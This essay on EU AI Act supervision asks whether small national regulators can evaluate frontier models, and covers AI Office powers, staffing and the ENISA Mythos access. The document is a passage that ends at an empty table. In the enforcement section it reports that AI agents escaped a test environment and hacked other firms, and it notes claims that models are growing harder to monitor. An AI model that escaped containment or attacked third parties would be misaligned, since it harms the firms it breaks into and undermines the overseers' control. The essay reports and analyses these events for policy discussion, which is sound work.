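# Can small national regulators evaluate frontier AI systems?

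## Who supervises AI models and AI systems in the European Union

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The Act's main provisions take effect in stages that run to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act covers software ranging from programs that sort job applications to the large models behind chatbots. The Commission enforces part of it, and authorities in the 27 member states enforce the rest.

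Some of those authorities are small, which raises the question of whether they can evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few large companies train these models, and each can sell the same model throughout the EU. Malta, with just over half a million inhabitants, has to appoint an authority with the same duties as its counterpart in Germany, which has more than 80 million. The authorities also come from different fields. As of April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a consumer protection centre as the contact point for Latvia, a cybersecurity agency for Italy, a communications regulator for Lithuania and a government minister for Ireland.

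How much technical skill these bodies need depends on which tasks the law gives them, and on what "evaluate" means.

### Models, systems and four kinds of check

A model is the trained part of an AI product that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The Act's term "general-purpose AI model" covers models that can do many tasks and that developers can build into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. An AI system is a product or service that runs on one or more models. ChatGPT is a system, and so is a program from an unrelated firm that sends each job application to GPT-5 and shows the recruiter a score.

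The Act has separate rules for models and systems. For systems, the duties increase with the risk. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems in listed fields such as employment, and requires chatbot makers to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also, among other duties, evaluate their models and mitigate risks. This category, which most obviously includes frontier models, covers any model that reaches a defined level of capability or that the Commission designates.

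A regulator can check a model or system in four ways, and they differ greatly in what they demand of its staff.

Document review means checking what a company has written about its model, without running the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Checking the replies is an example of document review.

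Output testing means running a product as a user would and recording what it does. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An inspector with a laptop can check this in an afternoon. Other output tests take more skill. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material where the provider has not built in adequate safeguards, and the only way to find out whether safeguards work is to try to get round them. Such "red-teaming" is a legitimate use of a system under the recitals of the regulation that introduced the ban, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full.

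Model evaluations are structured experiments that measure what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. To find out whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks, evaluators might connect it to a practice network, set it a series of increasingly difficult break-ins, repeat each one many times with the safeguards on and off, and count the successes. This requires computing power, deeper access to the model than a customer has, and people who know how to get the best performance out of it.

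An audit is an independent judgement on whether a company meets a stated standard, and it may rest on any of these checks. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits. A recital of the Digital Omnibus treats those audits and the platform's own risk assessment as the starting point for assessing any AI system the platform contains.

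### Who does what after the Digital Omnibus

The present division of work dates from 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force. The Commission's powers over models took effect six days later. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators fast-tracked the regulation so that new deadlines for high-risk systems would be in place before the old ones expired. The regulation also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise on its own.

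| Object of supervision | Supervisor | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | European Commission, through the AI Office | Article 88 |
| Systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions | Article 75(1)(a) |
| Systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are one | AI Office | Article 75(1)(b) |
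| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor | Article 74(9) |
| Other systems, and most organisations that use AI in their work | National AI authorities | Articles 70 and 74 |

activeMind.legal's *Article 88* gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so the two are legally the same institution. A national authority cannot supervise a general-purpose model itself, but it may ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks.

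For systems, the line depends mostly on who made what. The European Commission's *Article 75*, a consolidated version of the amended text, gives the AI Office exclusive competence when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. There are four exceptions:

- systems related to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices and machinery
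- systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not apply to systems inside very large platforms and search engines, all of which fall to the AI Office.

The Act also distinguishes the provider of a system, which develops it and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. A national authority supervises a hospital, school or employer that uses an outside provider's system.

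The legislators gave coherence as the main reason for this arrangement. The Commission already supervised the models, and the legislators argued in the recitals that it should also supervise the systems linked to them because of those systems' reach, except where a specialised national supervisor was already in place. This arrangement differs from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which the authority in a company's home country leads its cross-border cases. Marcelin, writing four months before the Omnibus passed, cited researchers who considered national enforcement still dominant in the AI Act and expected it to be uneven. The Omnibus has since reduced national authorities' share of enforcement, though mainly for products from the companies that train the models.

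### What the AI Office can demand

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office still regards these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases the dialogues do not resolve. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

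The first of the formal powers over models, set out in *Article 91*, allows the European Commission to request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, along with any further information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the European AI Board, in which each member state has one representative. It may do so to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient. Even when that information is sufficient, it may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access through an application programming interface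 (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another, or through other technical means, including access to source code. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the detailed procedure entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves.

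If the European Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* allows it to request that the provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A request for measures against a systemic risk requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Someone must therefore have tested the model before the Commission can request those measures, and document review cannot replace that testing. A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

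Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks up to €300 million. The €15 million ceiling applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €50 million still risks the full amount. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

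The AI Office has a second set of powers over the systems it supervises, closer to those of a traditional inspectorate. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* lists these powers. Officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. They may also order a company to give access to its system and explain how it works. The AI Office may ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf, or borrow that authority's experts if the authority agrees. It can impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover to force the company to cooperate.

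Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose penalties over a system, and that the rules on what restarts that period were still in draft in October 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

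### A developer's own chatbot

Suppose a company based outside the EU trains a frontier model and offers Europeans a chatbot that runs on it. This places the model on the EU market even if the company never sells the model separately, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its guidance on the Act. The company made both the model and the system, so the AI Office supervises both. The Office can request the model's documentation, evaluate the model, order access to the chatbot and inspect any offices the company has in the EU.

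Now suppose the Latvian consumer protection centre hears that the chatbot does not tell people writing in Latvian that they are talking to a machine. Its staff can open the chatbot and try it, like anyone else. They cannot order the company to change anything or hand anything over. What they can do is ask the AI Office to act, in a request that goes through Latvia's single point of contact, the one body in each country that handles such communication. Under Article 75(2a), the authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion, and the request has to contain:

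- the name of the provider or deployer
- the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for suspecting an infringement, with a description of any negative effects
- the name of the authority making the request.

The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months of receiving it, the office must tell the contact point either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. Article 75a also lets a national authority write to the AI Office on the looser test of "reason to suspect" a breach, but sets no deadline for an answer.

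The Latvian authority keeps more control over local users of the chatbot. If an employer in Riga uses it to rank job applicants, the employer is a deployer and answers to the national authority. If the authority has sufficient reason to believe that the chatbot itself breaks the rules when used for such a high-risk purpose, it must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate the chatbot's compliance.

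### A small firm's hiring tool

A firm with a dozen employees builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates using a frontier model rented from a large developer. Because the firm did not make the model, a national AI authority supervises the tool, while the AI Office supervises the model.

Employment is one of the fields in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Not every AI system in those fields counts as high-risk (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), but a tool that ranks job applicants does. The Omnibus moved the start date for the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the recitals include the late arrival of technical standards and the late establishment of the national authorities themselves.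 Until December 2027, an authority can hold the hiring tool only to the bans and transparency rules. Even after that, a tool already on the market is exempt from the high-risk requirements unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Once the rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 74* gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the data sets that the firm used to train, validate and test the system. The authority can also obtain the system's source code if it needs the code to assess conformity and if checks based on the data and documentation have failed or proved insufficient. It can test outputs too, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name.

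Suppose those tests show that the tool ranks applicants with foreign names lower. The authority then has evidence of a problem, but it may not know whether the cause is the firm's instructions to the model or the model itself. The firm may not know either. The amended Act requires the firm to have a written agreement with the developer on the information and technical access it needs to comply, but a firm of twelve people is unlikely to get much beyond the developer's standard terms.

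If the authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, and has made all appropriate efforts to get it, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). The AI Office then has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant to whether the tool complies. The national authority remains in charge of the case, unlike in the procedure for the chatbot, which has a four-month limit.

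The AI Office decides what information is relevant, though, and receiving it gives the authority no right to run its own experiments on the model. The authority can ask the Commission to conduct an evaluation under Article 88, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the firm can itself complain to the Commission that the developer has broken the rules for models.

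### A bank's system

A bank uses a licensed frontier model to build a system that scores loan applicants. Access to essential services is also an Annex III field, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and credit scoring is one of the listed uses, so the date is again 2 December 2027. Article 74 normally makes the national financial supervisor that already oversees the bank the AI authority too, as long as the AI system is directly connected with the financial service. A country may choose another authority if it ensures coordination.

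The financial supervisor can demand the same documents and data from the bank that another authority could demand from the hiring firm, and source code under the same conditions. It can also use the 30-day route to obtain information about the model. If the bank belongs to the euro area's joint banking supervision system, the supervisor should pass anything of interest to the European Central Bank.

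Small changes in the facts can change which authority is responsible. If the bank buys a finished scoring system from the company that trained the model, the AI Office supervises that company as provider, and the financial supervisor supervises the bank as deployer. A complaint about the product must then follow the four-month procedure. If the bank trains its own general-purpose model and builds the system on it, the AI Office supervises the model, but the financial supervisor still supervises the system under the exception for financial institutions. If the bank uses a licensed model to build a tool for recruiting its own staff, the financial supervisor has no special authority over the tool, because it has no direct connection with a financial service.

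### What remains for national authorities

National authorities supervise a large and varied set of products whose behaviour depends on frontier models, but the Act does not require them to evaluate the models themselves. An authority in Latvia or Malta, for example, does not have to establish whether a model could help build a weapon. However, a developer can update a model and so change how a hiring tool ranks people, even if the firm that sells the tool changes nothing. An authority needs at least competent output testing to notice such a change, and staff who can read a technical evaluation critically to understand what the AI Office sends back.

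Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 70*, each member state must give its authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources". The authorities must have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards. Governments must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. The Act does not set a minimum number of staff or a budget.

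There are four main proposals for where the expertise should sit. The first is a single European supervisor, which would concentrate scarce specialists, and the power to use them, in one institution. The second is to give national authorities the money and staff to do the technical work themselves, close to the people the products affect. The third is pooling, in which national authorities would still make the decisions but countries would share experts, tests and results. The fourth is to leave much of the testing to independent organisations, while regulators would set the standards and check the work.

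## The case for a single European supervisor

The EU already has a single supervisor for general-purpose models. Supporters of this arrangement want to keep it and extend it to more of the products that run on those models, so that one institution employs the specialists, holds the powers and makes the decisions. The Digital Omnibus extended central supervision to some of these products.

### Why the Commission asked for more systems

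The European Commission listed "centralising oversight" among the simplifications in its Omnibus proposal, published in November 2025. A company selling one chatbot across the EU faced the prospect of 27 supervisors, some not yet set up. The Commission's consultations had shown that member states were late in choosing their authorities and in approving the bodies that assess products, and it warned that such delays could make compliance much more expensive.

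The Commission also argued that a single supervisor would make oversight more consistent, which was the main reason legislators later gave in the recitals. If a company builds an assistant on its own model and adds it to its search engine, it can be subject to the Digital Services Act as well as the AI Act's separate rules for models and systems.

The Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The tasks included running an EU-level sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out AI systems. The Commission weighed the expense against savings for member states, which would no longer have to supervise the systems in question.

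The proposal came with a staff paper on costs and savings but no impact assessment. The Commission explained that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". This is surprising, since a shared pool of national experts was at least one other option besides central supervision. The Commission therefore set out what it hoped to gain from centralisation but did not show that centralisation would do better than the alternatives.

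Christoph (2026), an analyst outside the Commission, notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission itself fines model providers. He argues that this "avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement" across 27 national authorities. Critics have called some of those authorities underfunded and inconsistent.

### One model, 27 markets

The argument for a single supervisor is that a frontier model is much the same everywhere, so a second evaluation of it for the same risk will mostly reproduce the first. If a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network, it can do so for a user in Lisbon or in Riga. There are exceptions. For example, a safeguard might hold in English and fail in Latvian, and finding that failure would require an evaluator who writes Latvian.

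Evaluation also has high fixed costs. Before a team tests its first model, it needs secure computers, a set of test tasks, software to run them, access arrangements with the companies, and experienced evaluators. These costs hardly depend on how many countries use the results. If F is the cost of setting up such a team and v is the cost of evaluating one model, a single supervisor that evaluates m models spends F + mv. If 27 authorities each do the same work, they spend 27(F + mv) in total, and each gets nearly the same results.

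The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. Splitting them among the 27 member states would give each country about one and a half. Giving each country a team of 40 would take 1,080 specialists, more than seven times the AI Office's entire staff. It would also take twelve times the technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, which had about 90 in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

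The figure of 1,080 specialists is an upper bound, since the AI Act does not require a state like Malta to hire 40 model evaluators. But even teams of five would require 135 specialists across the EU, more than three times the size of the AI Office's unit, and each team would struggle to cover cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control at once.

Those specialists are hard to find. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that "the pool of European nationality AI talent is very small", and that many of these people move to the United States for higher pay. An interviewee in Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* said that authorities would need "some real experts" just to understand what companies were telling them. If every country recruits from the same pool, national authorities may end up taking specialists from one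 another.

If one national authority leads all the cases against a company, and the company can choose that authority by choosing where to put its European headquarters, it has a reason to pick a weak one. A single EU supervisor would remove that choice. Letting every authority act in its own market would too, but the company might then face 27 investigations of the same model.

The fixed costs and the shortage of specialists are good reasons to evaluate each frontier model once, in one place, but they do not show that the evaluators should also decide what to do about the results. National authorities could, in principle, share a laboratory and still make their own decisions. Only the argument about weak authorities and the Commission's wish for consistency favour a single decision-maker.

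### About 40 people

A single supervisor can also be too small. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for more than 200 people to implement the Act within a year. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) counted about 85 staff in the whole AI Office at the time, about 30 of whom worked on implementation.

Published figures for 2026 seem to conflict. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told the Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July, a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*,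 that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan's figure of 36 for the evaluation unit dates from the same week.

The larger figures cover the whole Office, including its teams for robotics, health and innovation policy. The smaller ones almost certainly all describe the AI safety unit, and a gap of four or five people could come from turnover, vacant posts or different rules about whom to count. "About 40" is a fair summary of the unit's size. Adding the compliance team gives about 72 people who work mainly on the rules, half the Office.

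According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain has argued that the Office needs at least 160 people by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. That is more than double the 72 people who do this work now. The Office's total of 145 is not the right comparison because it includes staff with other duties.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. It had said it would need 53 staff for the Omnibus, and redeploying 15 leaves exactly 38 to fill. The new posts therefore seem to match the Office's new work on AI systems, and would do little to help it evaluate models.

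Money is only part of the Office's difficulty in hiring. Transformer reported that in the autumn of 2025 the Office advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies could earn seven figures. The Office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring also takes several months, during which some candidates accept other jobs. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, about 19 months later, in July 2026.

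The UK's institute avoided several of these obstacles. It can pay more than ordinary civil service rates, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, and had about 250 staff by August 2025. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute that year. One institution can clearly assemble a large team in a few years, but it is less certain that the Commission can do so under its own staff rules. Centralisation makes this uncertainty more important because no other European body has the power to step in if the AI Office falls short.

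### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the AI Office's technical compliance dialogues with providers would continue and, if anything, intensify. These dialogues cover how providers assess and reduce risks.

There is a good case for working this way, because talking is quicker than litigation and suits an office with few specialists and much to learn about the companies' methods. But it depends on the companies believing that they will face something worse if they do not cooperate. Christoph made this point in May about the formal dialogues that can precede an evaluation or a corrective measure. He wrote that if these dialogues ended in "vague assurances without binding force", providers would conclude that the Office was reluctant to confront them.

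The formal requests of 24 August went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). They covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the Office called the document a "Simple request for information" and added further questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

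Christoph had recommended much the same thing, a general round of requests to set a baseline before any company was in trouble. But reading the answers would take a lot of staff time. Even if everyone in the safety and compliance teams did nothing else, there would be little more than two people per company. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, had advised the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years".

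In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), which drew on an AFP dispatch. A month later, Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that Euronews had learned the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms.

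In November the Commission sent the two companies more questions. According to an article that Uuk summarised, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

All of this is document review. There is no public sign that the AI Office has begun an evaluation under Article 92, which would let it test a model itself. Later in November, three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, were still urging EU leaders to move on from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. In an open letter, also in Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity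 to check those declarations. Unless the Office has started an evaluation without announcing it, it cannot yet request measures against a systemic risk.

Critics think the process has been too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) collected several of their complaints in October. Voss, a member of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field. A New York Times article based on more than 20 interviews found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

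According to the same article, it is unclear how far the Act covers the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release and the OpenAI agents were being tested at the time. Constantin also reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, and a supervisor with 400 evaluators would face the same dispute.

Four months is also a short time to judge a regulator. The Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act brought no fines in their first year either, as Christoph notes. So far, the office has shown that it can question dozens of companies at once and respond to incidents within weeks. It has not yet shown that it can test a frontier model and act on the result, which is the work it would do for everyone under the argument from fixed costs.

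### How Europe got access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

European politicians quickly asked whether the EU could examine such a model. The Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing that spring, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Piotr Müller, a Polish member, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied with her figures on the Office's staff and added that once the new powers took effect in August, access to models would become mandatory where necessary. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had by then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency,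 access to Mythos.

The offer did not bring immediate access. In June Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5, to a limited number of approved partners, while the Commission continued negotiating. The Commission gained the power to demand access on 2 August. On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Access to Mythos 5 came three months after its release, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported, and five months after the first Mythos model.

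A lack of skill does not explain it. The AI Office had cybersecurity specialists, ENISA's staff consists almost entirely of them, and ENISA was already testing the model when the Commission announced the access. The announcement included no results, so it does not show how well ENISA can test such a model.

Until August, the Commission could ask for access but had no legal power to demand it, so Anthropic could decide whom to admit and on what terms. The Commission's legal position after 2 August is less clear. It could have demanded access under Article 92 if the conditions were met, but the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and it is hard to say whether a model that only a few chosen partners can use qualifies. In September, the Commission declined to tell journalists which versions were available in the EU, according to the German news site heise, which KIberblick cites. Regnier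 credited the access to "constructive engagement" and did not mention any formal order.

The Commission's bargaining position therefore mattered throughout, and it was weaker than the size of the European market would suggest. Its main threat is to keep a model out of Europe, which has little force against a company that is itself withholding the model. Anthropic does, however, have other products to sell in Europe and good reasons to stay on friendly terms with its regulator. OpenAI's earlier agreement with ENISA suggests that much depended on each company's own policy.

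This episode partly supports the case for a single supervisor. If the Commission needed months to obtain access on behalf of 27 countries, an authority in Malta or Latvia negotiating alone would probably have waited longer, and Anthropic would probably not have welcomed 27 separate requests for its most sensitive model. But the access went to ENISA, a technical agency that does not supervise model providers under the AI Act, so the episode supports shared testing at least as much as a single supervisor. Testing at ENISA is also not an Article 92 evaluation, which the Commission has to open and which can lead to formal measures.

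*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that even with access, the Office still depends partly on providers' own criteria for what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers do not have to disclose these criteria as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. Hungary has proposed a more direct remedy, placing EU safety teams inside the companies' laboratories, but that would require many more people than the AI Office has.

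### A supervisor inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent regulator. The Commission's members also make trade policy, negotiate with foreign governments and try to attract investment. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office both enforces the rules on models and promotes "an innovative ecosystem" so that Europe gains economically from AI. Data protection authorities, by contrast, must by law be independent of their governments.

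The Commission is under political pressure. Soares reported that after it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another digital law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading frontier developers are American. The New York Times article that Uuk summarised in October described von der Leyen and her colleagues as undecided about whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks. An official who wants to open an evaluation of an American model works for people who are weighing those risks.

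So far the evidence that politics has influenced AI Act cases is circumstantial. The Commission did announce the Google fine, and the Court of Justice can review any fine the Commission imposes on a model provider. National supervision would not necessarily be more independent. Ireland's contact point under the AI Act is a government minister, and a small country that depends on American investment may find it harder than the Commission to resist a threat from the US government.

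Legislators also placed some limits on the Commission. Its original proposal would have let it specify the AI Office's powers to inspect systems through implementing acts, but the final law sets out those powers in Article 75a. Turning the Office into a separate EU agency with a protected mandate would be a stronger safeguard. This would keep a single supervisor and remove it from the commissioners' direct control, but it would require another amendment to the Act, and the agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of candidates.

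Supporters can point to two provisions of the amended Act in reply to the complaint that the Office is understaffed. Article 64(3) deals with the Office's resources, and Article 75a provides for the recovery of costs from companies. Charging the companies makes sense, since they create the need for supervision and can afford to pay for it. But Article 75a concerns AI systems, so it is not an obvious source of money for evaluating models. Funding alone would not secure specialists either, because the Commission's pay scales and citizenship rule would still apply to every post.

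A harder objection to answer is that a central supervisor is far from the people affected. A specialist in Brussels can find out whether a model can write malware, but is less likely to notice that a chatbot gives bad advice about Latvian tenancy law or misleads teenagers in Maltese. The Office has opened a complaint tool for people and businesses affected by the systems it supervises, and a separate channel for whistleblowers. It can also ask national authorities to carry out inspections or lend it experts. These measures help only if someone recognises the problem and reports it.

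Supervision is divided even within the Commission. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so one of its teams examines ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act while the AI Office examines it under the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at Interface, considers this division the main remaining gap and recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

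When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it wrote that success would also depend on member states properly designating national authorities and giving them enough resources.

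## The case for national authorities

Supporters of national supervision argue that Brussels is far from the people who use AI products, and that action should come from the authority that speaks their language, knows the local institutions and hears their complaints. They also argue that an independent national body can resist political pressure better than the Commission, that several authorities will catch problems a single one misses, and that most enforcement does not require a full model evaluation.

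### Governments, privacy authorities and consumer groups

The exceptions to central supervision that governments won in the Omnibus reflect the value of specialised knowledge. A financial supervisor that has inspected a bank for years knows how the bank lends, which helps it judge a credit-scoring system. During the negotiations, Ireland asked for the AI Act to have its own definition of "financial institution", according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a compilation of comments from 21 governments. A wider definition leaves more systems with national supervisors. Ireland also wanted the EU to consider a German suggestion to give countries more time to decide which bodies would supervise AI, which does little to strengthen the case for leaving the work with them.

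The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's data protection authorities. In January 2026 it adopted a joint opinion on the Omnibus proposal with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies supported simpler rules, but the Board's chair, Anu Talus, said that data protection authorities "must maintain a central role" wherever AI involves personal data. The two bodies also wanted these authorities to have a direct part in supervising the planned EU-level sandbox. The law firm Reed Smith notes in its summary of the opinion that the Commission's proposal gave the authorities no such role, although they take part in national sandboxes.

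The opinion's main warning about centralisation was that national authorities may be unable to step in if the AI Office has exclusive competence over a system and does nothing, according to a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The four-month deadline for the Office's reply partly addresses this concern, but the Office can still decline to act.

The Board had made a larger proposal in July 2024, recommending that governments appoint data protection authorities as the supervisors for many high-risk AI systems and as the national contact points under the AI Act. These authorities already handle complaints, investigate technology companies and have legal guarantees of independence. For some sensitive uses, including policing, border control and justice, the Act requires governments to choose either a data protection authority or a body with similar guarantees. Elsewhere governments are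 free to choose, and several, including those of Latvia, Italy and Lithuania, have chosen other bodies as their contact points. One reason to do so is that much of the Act deals with product safety, in which privacy lawyers have no particular expertise.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also addressed independence in *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024), a letter it sent to governments shortly before the Act entered into force. The Act requires national AI authorities to work independently and impartially, but Ireland still chose a minister as an authority. The argument from independence therefore supports particular national bodies more than national supervision in general.

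### Noticing a problem

Complaints are one way a national body learns about harm. After people in Italy reported deepfakes, the country's data protection authority, the Garante, investigated platforms that imitate voices and faces. It then issued a formal warning to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante Privacy, 2026).

Many authorities can together be more likely to notice a problem than one stronger supervisor. Suppose each of 27 authorities has only a 10% chance of noticing a given problem. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%, which is much better than a single supervisor with a 50% chance. Independence is a generous assumption, however, because authorities read the same news and often lack the same skills. If a chatbot fails only in Maltese, Malta's authority may be the only one with a real chance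 of finding out. The calculation also covers only noticing a problem, which takes fairly little effort. It gives no reason for 27 authorities to repeat an expensive evaluation.

A national authority may not know which AI systems are in use in its own country. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also coordinates the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands. In February 2026 it reported that there was limited public information about which AI hiring systems were available and which organisations used them. Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) recommends registration as part of the remedy. For similar reasons, the EDPB's joint opinion opposed a proposal to end registration for systems in a high-risk category that their providers consider harmless.

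### The Dutch test of voting advice

Data protection authorities began dealing with large AI models before the AI Act existed, so their record offers some evidence of what national bodies can do.

| Case | What the authority relied on | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
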